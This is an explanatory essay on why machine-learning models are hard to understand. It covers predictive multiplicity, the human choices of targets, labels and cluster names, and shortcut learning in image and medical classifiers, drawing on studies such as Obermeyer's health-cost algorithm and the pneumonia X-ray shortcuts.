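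*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of this law for networks without nonlinear functions, along with related laws for more realistic ones. Most of the paper's case for such a theory rests on coarse quantities. Within a family of networks, the test loss falls along a predictable curve as computing power, data and network size increase. Sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the current weights, also behaves regularly. When each gradient descent step uses the whole training set, sharpness typically rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then hovers there, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives a sharpness of about 200.

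Simon and colleagues also review work that reduces the guesswork in initialisation. Theorists have worked out how the scale of the starting weights and the learning rate should change with a network's width, so builders can tune these settings on a small network and carry them over to a large one. But they concede that the exact dynamics of the weights usually can't be calculated, and that no theory can yet use the data and the network's design alone to reliably predict how fast the loss will fall with scale.

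Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested sensitivity to individual starting weights, which Stein and Raidl had treated as less important than the strategy. They made two copies of an image classifier, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness fixed. Changing a single starting weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions. To check this, they measured the loss along a straight line between the two sets of final weights and found that it rose in between. Reordering the units to match did not remove the rise, so the copies probably differed in more than the order of their units, although a better matching method might show otherwise.

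The sensitivity faded quickly. The same disturbances had much less effect when applied just 0.5% of the way through training. Making the network wider and shallower and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start together reduced the effect further, but did not eliminate it. Networks that had already trained on another task were far more stable, although more of this earlier training made some language models less stable.

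These results support Stein and Raidl's claim that the sensitivity exists, and even strengthen it, since changing one weight is a smaller change than adopting a new strategy. They also suggest that builders can greatly reduce the sensitivity and still have a network that learns. The claim of irreducibility is most convincing for the exact path of the weights and weaker for coarse behaviour, which Stein and Raidl also count as part of learning opacity. They recommend looking for the right level of coarse description.

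A builder with a good theory of training might still not know what category her classifier has learned. Simon and colleagues describe a regularity called neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer tends to gather the training cases of each category tightly around a centre, with the centres equally far apart. This holds for many kinds of category, so it doesn't help the builder of a spam filter predict which new emails will land near which centre. Simon and colleagues expect their kind of theory to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own.

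### Equally accurate models that disagree

Different weights matter to someone awaiting a decision only if they change the decision, and they often do. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes it as many models reaching nearly identical accuracy while making conflicting predictions about the same cases. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set and their disagreement predictive multiplicity.

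Two models' test scores don't show how often the models disagree. Suppose each model judges 900 of 1,000 loan applicants correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. They agree about every applicant if they make the same 100 mistakes, but they disagree about 200 applicants if none of their mistakes overlap.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data. The builder treats these models as interchangeable, but they may behave very differently in use. For example, the review classifier that relies on length could do as well on the test data as one that relies on words of praise, but do worse on a site where everyone writes two-line reviews. The builder did not choose between the two rules, and her test results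 gave her no reason to prefer either.

To measure disagreement about one person, researchers train several models and compare their predictions. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists some of the measures in use. Suppose five equally accurate models assess a loan applicant, and three approve her and two refuse her. Six of the ten possible pairs of models disagree, so the pairwise disagreement is 0.6. If the bank uses a sixth model that refuses her, three of the five conflict with it, so the discrepancy is also 0.6. The prediction range is the gap between the highest and lowest estimated probabilities. If the estimates run from 0.38 to 0.57, the range is 0.19, and a cutoff of 0.5 falls between the lowest and highest estimates.

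*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) measured the problem in medical classifiers across several datasets and network designs. More accurate models agreed more often, because two models that are both right must give the same answer. But with any single model, some patients' predictions still depended on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. Fixing the seed would make a run repeatable, but the choice of seed would still be arbitrary.

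It is less clear how many people this affects. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), on predicting reoffending, argues that worst-case analyses may greatly overstate the problem. Having many similarly accurate models does little harm if their predictions mostly agree. If the two loan models above shared 80 of their 100 mistakes, they would disagree about 40 applicants rather than 200. But even when disagreement is low on average, it can be concentrated among certain people. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* reports earlier findings that predictions vary most near the boundary between categories, and that the variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

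*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) holds that multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about individual cases, is inherent in training and is not the fault of the company that supplies the system. It does seem to be inherent, since perfect accuracy is rarely possible and imperfect models can err on different cases. But a builder can train several models to find the cases on which they disagree, and send those cases to a person. If she never checks, she may mistake one model's answer for the only one the data support. Even a complete statement of that model's rule would then only partly explain why an applicant was refused, because another training run could have produced an equally accurate rule that approved the same applicant.

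### Systems built by many teams

A large mail service or bank runs many models inside ordinary software written by hundreds of people. Large programs are hard to understand even without machine learning, because nobody has read all the code and the modules depend on one another in ways that no single programmer remembers. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell treats this as a source of opacity for insiders, but distinguishes it from the difficulty peculiar to machine learning. Someone who has read every line of a learning program still has to understand what it does when it runs on data.

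In practice the two difficulties compound each other. A mail service might have one team that trains the spam model, another that maintains a list of suspicious senders, and a third that combines the two scores and sets the threshold. When the first team retrains its model on newer mail, the model's accuracy stays the same, but some individual scores change because of predictive multiplicity. The third team chose its threshold to suit the old scores, so different emails now end up in the spam folder, although nobody has changed the code that puts them there.

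Engineers call such changes in predictions "churn". According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), churn that brings no gain in accuracy can needlessly disrupt software others have built around an earlier model, and a large body of research tries to reduce it. The mail service can make churn worse if its spam team uses customers' complaints as labels, because the new threshold changes which emails customers see and complain about, and so changes the data for the next model. When a courier's invoice then goes missing, the spam team can show that its model is as accurate as before, and the third team can show that its threshold hasn't moved. To find the cause, someone has to compare the old and new scores for that invoice, which is possible only if the service kept the old model.

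## The choices people make: targets, labels and names for clusters

Nobody at the mail service could say why the courier's invoice had vanished, but people there had decided to use customers' complaints as labels, to sort mail into two folders, and to separate the two at a certain score. In *Unsupervised by any other name* (2019), Bechmann and Bowker go through two models from their own work with Facebook data and note where somebody had to decide what would count as a category. They are disputing a common view of machine learning that leaves such decisions out, in which a program with enough data finds whatever categories the data contain and people only read off the result. They find versions of this view in writers as different as Chris Anderson, an editor of *Wired* magazine, and the philosopher Bruno Latour.

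They divide a builder's work into five stages: defining the task and its possible outcomes, gathering data, selecting a model, preparing the data, and training and deploying the model. Builders may take these in a different order, and they go back to earlier stages when they dislike the results.

### A topic model and a gender classifier

One of the two models had no labels, so it is the better test of the claim. It sorted the content that people saw in their Facebook news feeds into topics, using a standard method called latent Dirichlet allocation. The method assumes that each post is a mixture of topics, and that each topic is a list of words with a probability for each word. To get the probability of a word in a post, the program multiplies each topic's share of the post by the word's probability in that topic, then adds up the results. If a post is 70% topic A and 30% topic B, and "goal"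 has a probability of 0.02 in A and 0.001 in B, then "goal" should make up 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143, or about 1.4%, of the words. The program starts with only the words, without topic names such as "football", and searches for topics and shares that fit the words well.

Someone has to tell a topic model how many topics to find. With ten, football and handball might share a topic, while with a hundred, football might split into match reports and transfer rumours. Bechmann and Bowker describe how people cleaned the text with an idea already in mind of what a meaningful cluster would look like, then interpreted the clusters and placed them under broader headings by hand. The choices they list across the two cases include ignoring data that seem to carry no meaning, translating everything into one language, and removing people who share very little or a great deal. Someone who posts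 rarely and in a minority language could therefore have no effect on the final topics.

Cleaning data can remove the cases that would have shown a category to be wrong. Bechmann and Bowker cite Antonia Walford's study of environmental sensors in the Brazilian rainforest. The scientists' databases routinely excluded any reading outside a permitted range, so an anomaly could disappear before anyone noticed it.

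Bechmann and Bowker conclude that the seemingly unsupervised model became "extremely supervised". That stretches the word, because nobody told the program which topic any post belonged to, and setting the number of topics to fifty doesn't settle which words end up together. They also present both cases as illustrations rather than as findings. But a small decision about preparation can change clusters completely, as the shop that sorts its customers with k-means would discover if it had only these four:

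| Customer | Visits per month | Spending per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | $100 |
| Ben | 20 | $110 |
| Cara | 2 | $300 |
| Dev | 20 | $310 |

If the builder enters spending in dollars, Ann is about 21 units from Ben and 200 from Cara. The tightest two groups are then Ann with Ben and Cara with Dev, which a manager might call small spenders and big spenders. If the builder enters spending in hundreds of dollars, Ann is 18 units from Ben but only 2 from Cara. The same customers, still without labels, then group most tightly as Ann with Cara and Ben with Dev, the occasional and the frequent visitors. Builders usually rescale features so that the choice of units doesn't accidentally determine the groups, but any rescaling sets how much a visit counts relative to a dollar.

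The data limit which groups the builder can produce. If all four customers had visited equally often, no choice of units would have produced a group of frequent visitors.

Bechmann and Bowker's other model was supervised. It used Inception v3, a standard image-recognition network, to predict whether the person who uploaded a picture to Facebook was female or male. The pictures could show anything, so the label described someone who might not appear in the image. The network could use only differences in what women and men tended to post.

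The builders first decided to allow two outcomes, woman and man. The model therefore gives one of them for every picture, even if the person who uploaded it is neither, and its accuracy score won't reveal a problem if the labels have the same two values. The choice of model also brought in decisions made elsewhere, since a builder who starts from a pretrained network inherits weights and categories from earlier training that may be poorly documented. Bechmann and Bowker suggest reading through the errors for people who don't fit the stereotypes. If the network attributes a woman's pictures of motorcycles to a man, for example, the builders could see that they need more varied examples or further subcategories when they retrain.

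### Making the ground truth

Builders often call a collection of cases with agreed answers the "ground truth", although people have to decide on those answers. For the book *The Constitution of Algorithms*, the sociologist Florian Jaton spent four years studying a computer science laboratory that specialised in digital images, where he watched people make a ground truth. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) follows a group there that was designing an algorithm for saliency detection, the task of finding the parts of a picture that attract attention.

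Jaton found that the group's problem was a provisional result of long collective work, rather than a clear starting point for collecting data. That work drew on the scientists' habits, desires, skills and values. It produced a ground truth, which the group used both to shape the algorithm and to measure how well it performed.

The double use matters because the same output can score well or badly depending on whose answers the test contains. Suppose a dog covers 300 pixels of a photograph and a ball covers 100. One algorithm marks both objects and a second marks only the dog. If the ground truth contains only the dog, the first algorithm has a precision of 75%, since 100 of its 400 pixels count as mistakes, and the second is perfect. If the ground truth contains both objects, the first is perfect and the second has a recall of 75%.

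Jaton's group had a difficulty of this kind, according to Bechmann and Bowker's summary of the case. The scientists wanted to handle photographs with more than one object in focus. Their work was rejected because their model did worse on single-focus pictures than rival models that other researchers had finely tuned for such pictures. They had to establish their own training set to get their results accepted. To change what counted as salient, the group needed a good algorithm and also enough standing in its field to get a new ground truth accepted.

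People who disagree about the ground truth in saliency detection can at least look at the picture. Bechmann and Bowker think the idea of a ground truth is less sound when the data are records of behaviour on social media. A builder who trains on past clicks assumes that people will repeat their preferences across the different settings in which they use the service, and that the service has not influenced what they clicked.

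### ImageNet's categories of people

Builders can also take their labels from an existing list without examining it. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images first presented in 2009, takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English words arranged from general to specific. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, checked whether candidate images matched each word. This worked well for dogs and teapots, but WordNet also has a branch for kinds of people, with entries such as "kleptomaniac", "hypocrite" and various slurs, and ImageNet came to include photographs of people under many of them.

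In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford drew wide attention to these labels with ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied them to visitors' photographs. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020), who included some of ImageNet's creators, reviewed the branch's 2,832 categories of people in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. They marked 1,593 of these (56%) as offensive or sensitive and set about removing them, along with about 600,000 images. Of the remaining 1,239, they judged that only 158 could be recognised reliably from a picture, which is about one in eighteen of the original categories.

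The figures reflect two separate mistakes. Some labels were insulting to the people in the photographs. Others were harmless words for things a camera can't record, so workers had to guess from clothes, setting or stereotype. A network trained on such guesses would learn to reproduce them. Bechmann and Bowker assume, based on 1960s studies of hired research workers, that labelling by paid crowds is subjective and depends on the setting. ImageNet supports this assumption, though the builders' list of labels was more at fault than the workers.

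The removal had a limited effect on existing models. Most image classifiers of the period used a smaller ImageNet set of 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Deleting a label from a dataset also doesn't change a network already trained on it.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

A target, the quantity that a model learns to predict, can do more damage than an offensive label because it looks neutral. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Databases don't record who needs extra care, so the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, without using race as an input. The hospital in the study automatically identified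 patients in the top 3% of scores for its care programme.

Black patients made up 17.7% of that top group. The researchers ran a simulation to estimate what the share would be if patients with the same score were equally sick. They replaced relatively healthy White patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the line were equally sick. The Black share rose to 46.5%.

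The model learned its target: it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This was partly because Black patients had less access to care, and patients who couldn't get to a doctor looked healthy because their costs were low.

The researchers then trained new models on the same data and changed only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer worked with them on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the racial gap in illness among patients with equal scores by 84%.

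This is much stronger evidence of human control than the Facebook cases, because the researchers varied one choice and measured the result. To do so, they needed to know each patient's race, but not how any of the models combined its inputs. Builders often leave race or gender out of the data to avoid discriminating. Bechmann and Bowker argue that a model may still discriminate, because other features may carry the same information, and that without the missing data builders cannot test for discrimination or correct it.

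### People sorted without words

Builders seem further removed from the categories when a program sorts people into clusters. *We Are Data* (Cheney-Lippold, 2017) describes algorithms that assign people identities based on their searches, likes, clicks and purchases, then reassign them as new data arrive. The legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy (2013) wrote of "data behaviourism", in which companies produce knowledge about people's preferences without considering their motives or what they say about themselves. Mark Andrejevic, Alison Hearn and Helen Kennedy (2015) used the term "post-textual" in a similar discussion. Older schemes for sorting people, such as a census or a psychologist's list of personality types, depended on words and on theories about what the words meant. A clustering program needs neither, so a phone company can send group 17 a discount without anyone asking what its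 members have in common.

Kotliar (2017), in *Coding Against Culture*, doubted that language had dropped out of the sorting of users. He interviewed forty people in Israel's data analytics industry, which builds user profiles for other companies, and found that language and expert knowledge still played an important part. His later article *Data orientalism* (2020) follows a start-up he calls Extractive, which sold profiles of phone customers to telecommunication companies in China, Singapore and the Philippines. Many of these customers used prepaid cards, so the phone companies knew almost nothing about them until the customers logged in to an app through Facebook.

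Extractive's executives described their algorithm much as the theorists did. They called it "language-agnostic" because it used records of what people had liked, shared and commented on instead of the text they wrote. The same method could sort speakers of Chinese, Russian or Hebrew into almost any number of groups.

But the company had to sell the results, and a vice president told Kotliar that it couldn't offer clients a million tiny groups. It offered thirty, meant to cover everyone in the world, with English names such as "hipster", "globetrotter", "techie", "artsy" and "sporty" that it never translated. Kotliar argues that the names come from a Westernised, consumerist picture of people, close to the lifestyle types that American marketers developed from the 1960s. Executives who said their algorithm disregarded culture also described East Asian customers to him in crude stereotypes,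 as people who loved spam and had no concern for privacy.

The theorists and Kotliar describe different steps. The clustering may run without words, as the theorists say, while people choose how many groups to offer and what to call them. The relative importance of these steps depends on how a client uses the result. The name has no effect if the phone company's software picks discounts by group number, but a manager who reads "globetrotter" and designs a roaming package is responding mainly to the name.

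### What a name tells you about a cluster

In the 2017 paper, Kotliar asked whether such names shed light on the algorithm or were another way to obscure it. In *The return of the social* (2020), he mostly takes the second view. He argues that workers attach verbal labels to quantitative clusters arbitrarily, and that it is implausible to regard a category as explainable just because it has a name.

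Extractive might call a cluster of 1,000 customers "sporty" because 600 of them follow sports pages, compared with 200 in a typical 1,000. The name is informative, since members are three times as likely as other customers to follow sport, but it is false of 400 of them. Those 400 may be in the cluster because they use their phones late at night or belong to the same kinds of groups as the sports fans. Builders also can't tell from the name which new customers will join the cluster, since many sports fans might not.

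Kotliar's "arbitrarily" is therefore too strong for a name like this one, which has some basis in the data. To find out how much, a company could give the name to people who have not seen the cluster and ask them to pick out its members from a mixed list of customers. Extractive relied on a weaker test, which was to show a senior manager in Singapore his own profile. He was delighted that it described him as sporty, because he did love sports, but his agreement is very weak evidence if half of all managers would have said the same. Interviews can establish that people chose the names, but not how well the names fit.

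Names also depend on who gives them. *Cognitive Relevance Transform for Population Re-Targeting* reports a study in which an algorithm formed sixteen clusters of pictures of Asian food for each of two populations, called ASIA and ENG. People then labelled the clusters, and the researchers merged any that received the same label. This left ten categories for ENG and seven for ASIA, although the researchers had expected people familiar with the food to make finer distinctions. Both sets included "noodle" and "meatball", but only ENG had "soup" and only ASIA had "intestine". The underlying clusters may also have differed, so the naming may not explain all of the contrast. But the sixteen ASIA clusters can't be recovered from their seven names.

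### Categories made from other categories

Extractive could call the manager sporty only because something had already classified the pages he liked as about sport. Fourcade and Healy (2017) argue in *Categories All the Way Down* that scores and rankings normally depend on earlier classifications in this way. For example, a lender cuts a continuous score into bands such as "good" and "subprime". People begin to treat the bands as kinds of borrower, and the bands become an input to the next score. After several rounds, it becomes hard to tell where any of the categories began.

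A builder who uses such data depends on choices made by strangers. Fourcade and Healy give the example of credit limits. Credit scores commonly depend on how much of the available limit a customer is using. Someone who owes $1,000 on a card with a $4,000 limit is using 25% of it. If the bank lowers the limit to $2,000, she is using 50%, and her score falls although she has done nothing. A builder who uses that score as an input feature will see a riskier applicant.

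In one medical study, the group names came from borrowed categories. *Leveraging genomic diversity for discovery in an electronic health record linked biobank* describes how researchers at UCLA used DNA to divide 3,331 patients, whom an earlier step had put in an East Asian American ancestry group, into finer groups. They compared each patient with people in an existing reference collection and used the collection's five population names: Han Chinese, Southern Han Chinese, Dai Chinese, Japanese and Kinh Vietnamese. They call this step clustering, but the method, *k*-nearest neighbours, gives each new case the most common label among the labelled cases closest to it, which is usually called supervised learning. The reference collection has no Korean samples, so this step can't label a patient "Korean", even if the patient is of Korean descent. Bechmann and Bowker's description of a supposedly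 unsupervised method fits this example better than it fits their own topic model.

Even with nesting, people can sometimes see how a category arose. Fourcade and Healy discuss how the magazine *US News and World Report* ranks American law schools by combining test scores, grades, spending and a reputation survey. The weights are open to question, but anyone can examine and debate the inputs, and the schools work hard to improve on each one. With deep learning, they write, it is often impossible in practice to identify the role of individual inputs.

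### Sorting with nobody in view

People can dispute a category only if they know it exists. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, compare machine learning with older state and business bureaucracies, which also governed by sorting people. They draw on the philosopher Ian Hacking's observation that categories of people are interactive. Someone who learns how an institution has classified her may grow into the description or contest it, and the institution may then revise the category.

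Their main example is American credit. Until the 1970s lenders openly judged applicants by sex, race and marital status, or refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black (redlining). Anyone could see the pattern on a map. Individual credit scores replaced these categories with a number for each person, which was harder to oppose collectively. Later models added weak signals such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Borrowers whose phones are often low on battery don't know that they are being grouped together, so they can't organise.

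Farrell and Fourcade write that the people who classify "disappear behind an algorithmic curtain". Netflix, for instance, assigns each viewer to one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities", and what people watch may in principle alter the classification scheme itself. Farrell and Fourcade point out that a company still decides what its algorithm should maximise, even though it can present such groups as simply reflecting what users want. A social media firm may choose the time people spend scrolling, while Amazon cares more about sales.

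Visibility protected people less in the past than this comparison might suggest. Redlining was visible and still lasted for decades, and Farrell and Fourcade acknowledge that bureaucracies often ignored complaints, especially from marginalised groups. But people can't complain about a category that is hidden from them, and it still affects them. In a dissertation, Kőszeghy (2024) argues that social reality, including kinds constructed through data-driven algorithms, now depends less on what people think than philosophers have traditionally held. The borrowers with flat batteries would be an example, because they can pay more for a loan even if neither they nor the lender has any concept of such a group.

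Showing people the names wouldn't solve the problem. If Extractive told a customer he was a "hipster", he could object to the word and the company could replace it with "alternative", but his cluster and any offers that depended on it would stay the same.

Love (2026), in *The algorithmic other*, goes further and argues that such systems translate old social hierarchies into computational terms, so that talk of bias and fairness doesn't go deep enough. The hospital software partly supports this, since unequal access to care entered the model through cost. But most of the measured gap closed when the manufacturer tried a different target, even though the hierarchy outside the hospital had not changed. How much of such a hierarchy reaches the output therefore depends partly on the choice of target, which a builder can revise.

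### Removing a label without repairing the category

Fourcade and Healy recall an error by Google's photo software, which labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. The engineers could not isolate and fix that one mistake inside the classifier, so they stopped the software from labelling any photo "gorilla". They had complete control over the list of possible labels, but whatever in the network had grouped those pictures together was still there. The software could also no longer label pictures of actual gorillas correctly.

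The builders' choices differ in how much they determine. A person who writes the list of labels determines which answers are possible. The person who picks the target determines what counts as an error, and so what training is meant to reduce. The hospital figures show that this choice strongly affects results across the whole population of cases, but Obermeyer and colleagues could not have named in advance the particular patients who would move into the top 3%. A builder who sets the number of clusters knows how many groups she will get, but not who will be in them. Naming a cluster afterwards doesn't change its membership unless people act on the name in ways that affect the next round of data.

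Builders can also influence which properties of a case count and where the cutoff falls, since the stages Bechmann and Bowker list include selecting features, weighting them and setting thresholds. Training determines the rest, including, in a neural network, how the layers combine the features and so which of two similar cases gets the higher score. A builder who dislikes the result can change the target or the data and train again, as the hospital researchers did, and compare who is selected each time. She can do this without being able to state the model's rule, like the builder who retrained her spam filter on fake delivery notices.

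## When the learned category differs from the intended one

A model can label nearly every case correctly using a rule its builders never intended. For example, a review classifier might rely on the length of a review.

In an invented example, a builder wants a model to tell photos of sheep from photos of goats. She has 1,000 training photos, half of each animal. Of the sheep, 475 stand on grass and 25 on rock. Of the goats, 475 stand on rock and 25 on grass. Assume a rule based on the animal's shape would get every photo right. A rule based only on the ground, where grass means sheep and rock means goat, would give the same answer for 950 photos, or 95%.

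| Photos, half sheep and half goats | Correct by shape | Correct by ground |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 training photos | 1,000 | 950 |
| 1,000 from a farm where all the animals stand on grass | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 from a farm where 95% of sheep stand on rock and 95% of goats on grass | 1,000 | 50 |

If the model learns the ground rule, it will be about 95% accurate on held-out photos from the original farms, and the builder may be satisfied. The model may well learn the ground first, because it fills most of each picture and differs in colour, while telling a goat from a shorn sheep takes finer detail. Only the 50 unusual photos can reveal the difference. If the builder looks through the errors and finds sheep on rock and goats on grass, she can guess the rule. If her collection had contained no such photos, both rules would have scored 100%, and no test on it could have told them apart.

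*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut" for a rule like this, which does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. A shortcut differs from a badly chosen target, such as cost used in place of need, because it can arise even when every label is correct.

### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York, and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They scored their models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A network trained on images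 from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled collection but only 20% of the others. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861. When the pooled model was tested on one hospital system at a time, so that knowing the hospital didn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

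Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify which of the two hospital systems an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in a corner of the image. But most individual regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from each system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of pneumonia cases from each system varied.

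| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at those two systems | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did at the hospitals they were trained on, but all four unbalanced models did worse at Indiana than the balanced one. This is stronger evidence than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could have had many causes. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. That may also be why models trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone did not do significantly worse at Indiana than at the hospital they were trained on.

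Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the difficulty. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error in the test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand, after the network had separated the departments.

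Builders can train a model not to rely on an unintended cue, but they must first suspect that cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia model trained so that its predictions would not depend on the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the chest. This direction can differ between sicker and healthier patients. The model did better at outside hospitals than a standard model.

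### Covid-19 and the letters on the film

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network from similar data. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH, so any systematic difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly.

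The network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues looked for explanations other than the network having learned the wrong category. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop also persisted when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19 in it, which made the two sets of labels more alike. A network trained on Spanish data, where positive and negative images came from one region, also did badly on images from elsewhere.

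The researchers then edited the images. X-rays carry a letter or other marker to show left and right, and its style differed between the sources. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the model's log odds of Covid-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds.

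DeGrave and colleagues also warn that tests at new hospitals can miss a shortcut. If men have the disease more often than women at every hospital, a model that recognises men will do better than chance everywhere, even if it detects no sign of the disease in the lungs. An outside test can therefore show that a rule works at other hospitals without showing that it is the intended rule.

Ratti uses two conditions for control to describe what scientists lose in such cases. A tool meets the "tracking" condition if it conforms to the field's standards, such as diagnosing disease from signs of disease. It meets the "tracing" condition if scientists can follow how it reaches its results. Ratti counts shortcuts as failures of tracking. The marker experiment suggests that builders can detect such a failure without much tracing, because DeGrave and colleagues found what the network responded to without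 explaining how its layers computed the answer.

### A tag on a horse and the skin of an elephant

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses well in a standard collection of everyday photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a text tag in a corner naming the source. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these pictures, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. The title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' posture.

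A tag is irrelevant to identifying horses, but it is harder to say whether a model that relies on texture has learned the wrong rule. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and a standard network trained on ImageNet chose it about 22% of the time. The network's builders had never specified which cue should count, and in ordinary photographs elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant.

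The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photos in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained the same kind of network on them. This network classified by shape 81% of the time. Size and more varied data may have a similar effect. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that a much larger network did so 87% of the time. The preference for texture therefore depended on the particular network and its training data, and builders could change it once they could measure it.

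Recent language models still learn shortcuts. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) that these models can associate a subject with the usual grammatical pattern of questions about it. A model that has seen many questions built like "Where is Paris located?" may answer "France" to a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech. They found signs of this in large models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal it, because sensible questions about places have both the usual pattern and the usual meaning.

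### Race in an X-ray

People could see the metal token and the horse tag once they knew where to look, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues could not find the cue that their models used in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using nine collections of medical images. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays and about 0.81 for mammograms, although radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from such images.

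The researchers tested several explanations. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, left the AUC at about 0.95. Most single patches covering a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole image. The models even did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

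However, when the researchers trained a model on data in which the racial groups had the same distribution of diseases, its AUC fell to 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more to the model's predictions than the test with diagnoses alone suggested, although balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from.

The worry is that diagnostic models, like networks trained to recognise race, pick up information about race and then use it. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, provides evidence on whether they pick it up. The researchers took a network trained to detect disease, froze all its layers except the last, and trained a new last layer to predict race, which reached an AUC of 0.86. The frozen layers therefore carried information about race, but the original last layer may not have used it.

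*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 0.64, from the same kind of test. That test used four racial and ethnic groups, one image per patient and only frontal views, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The paper also reviews work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in diagnostic models as in a network trained only on everyday photographs. If so, learning to diagnose may not have added any. Standard chest X-ray models miss disease more often in Black patients, but according to the paper's review, such gaps tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

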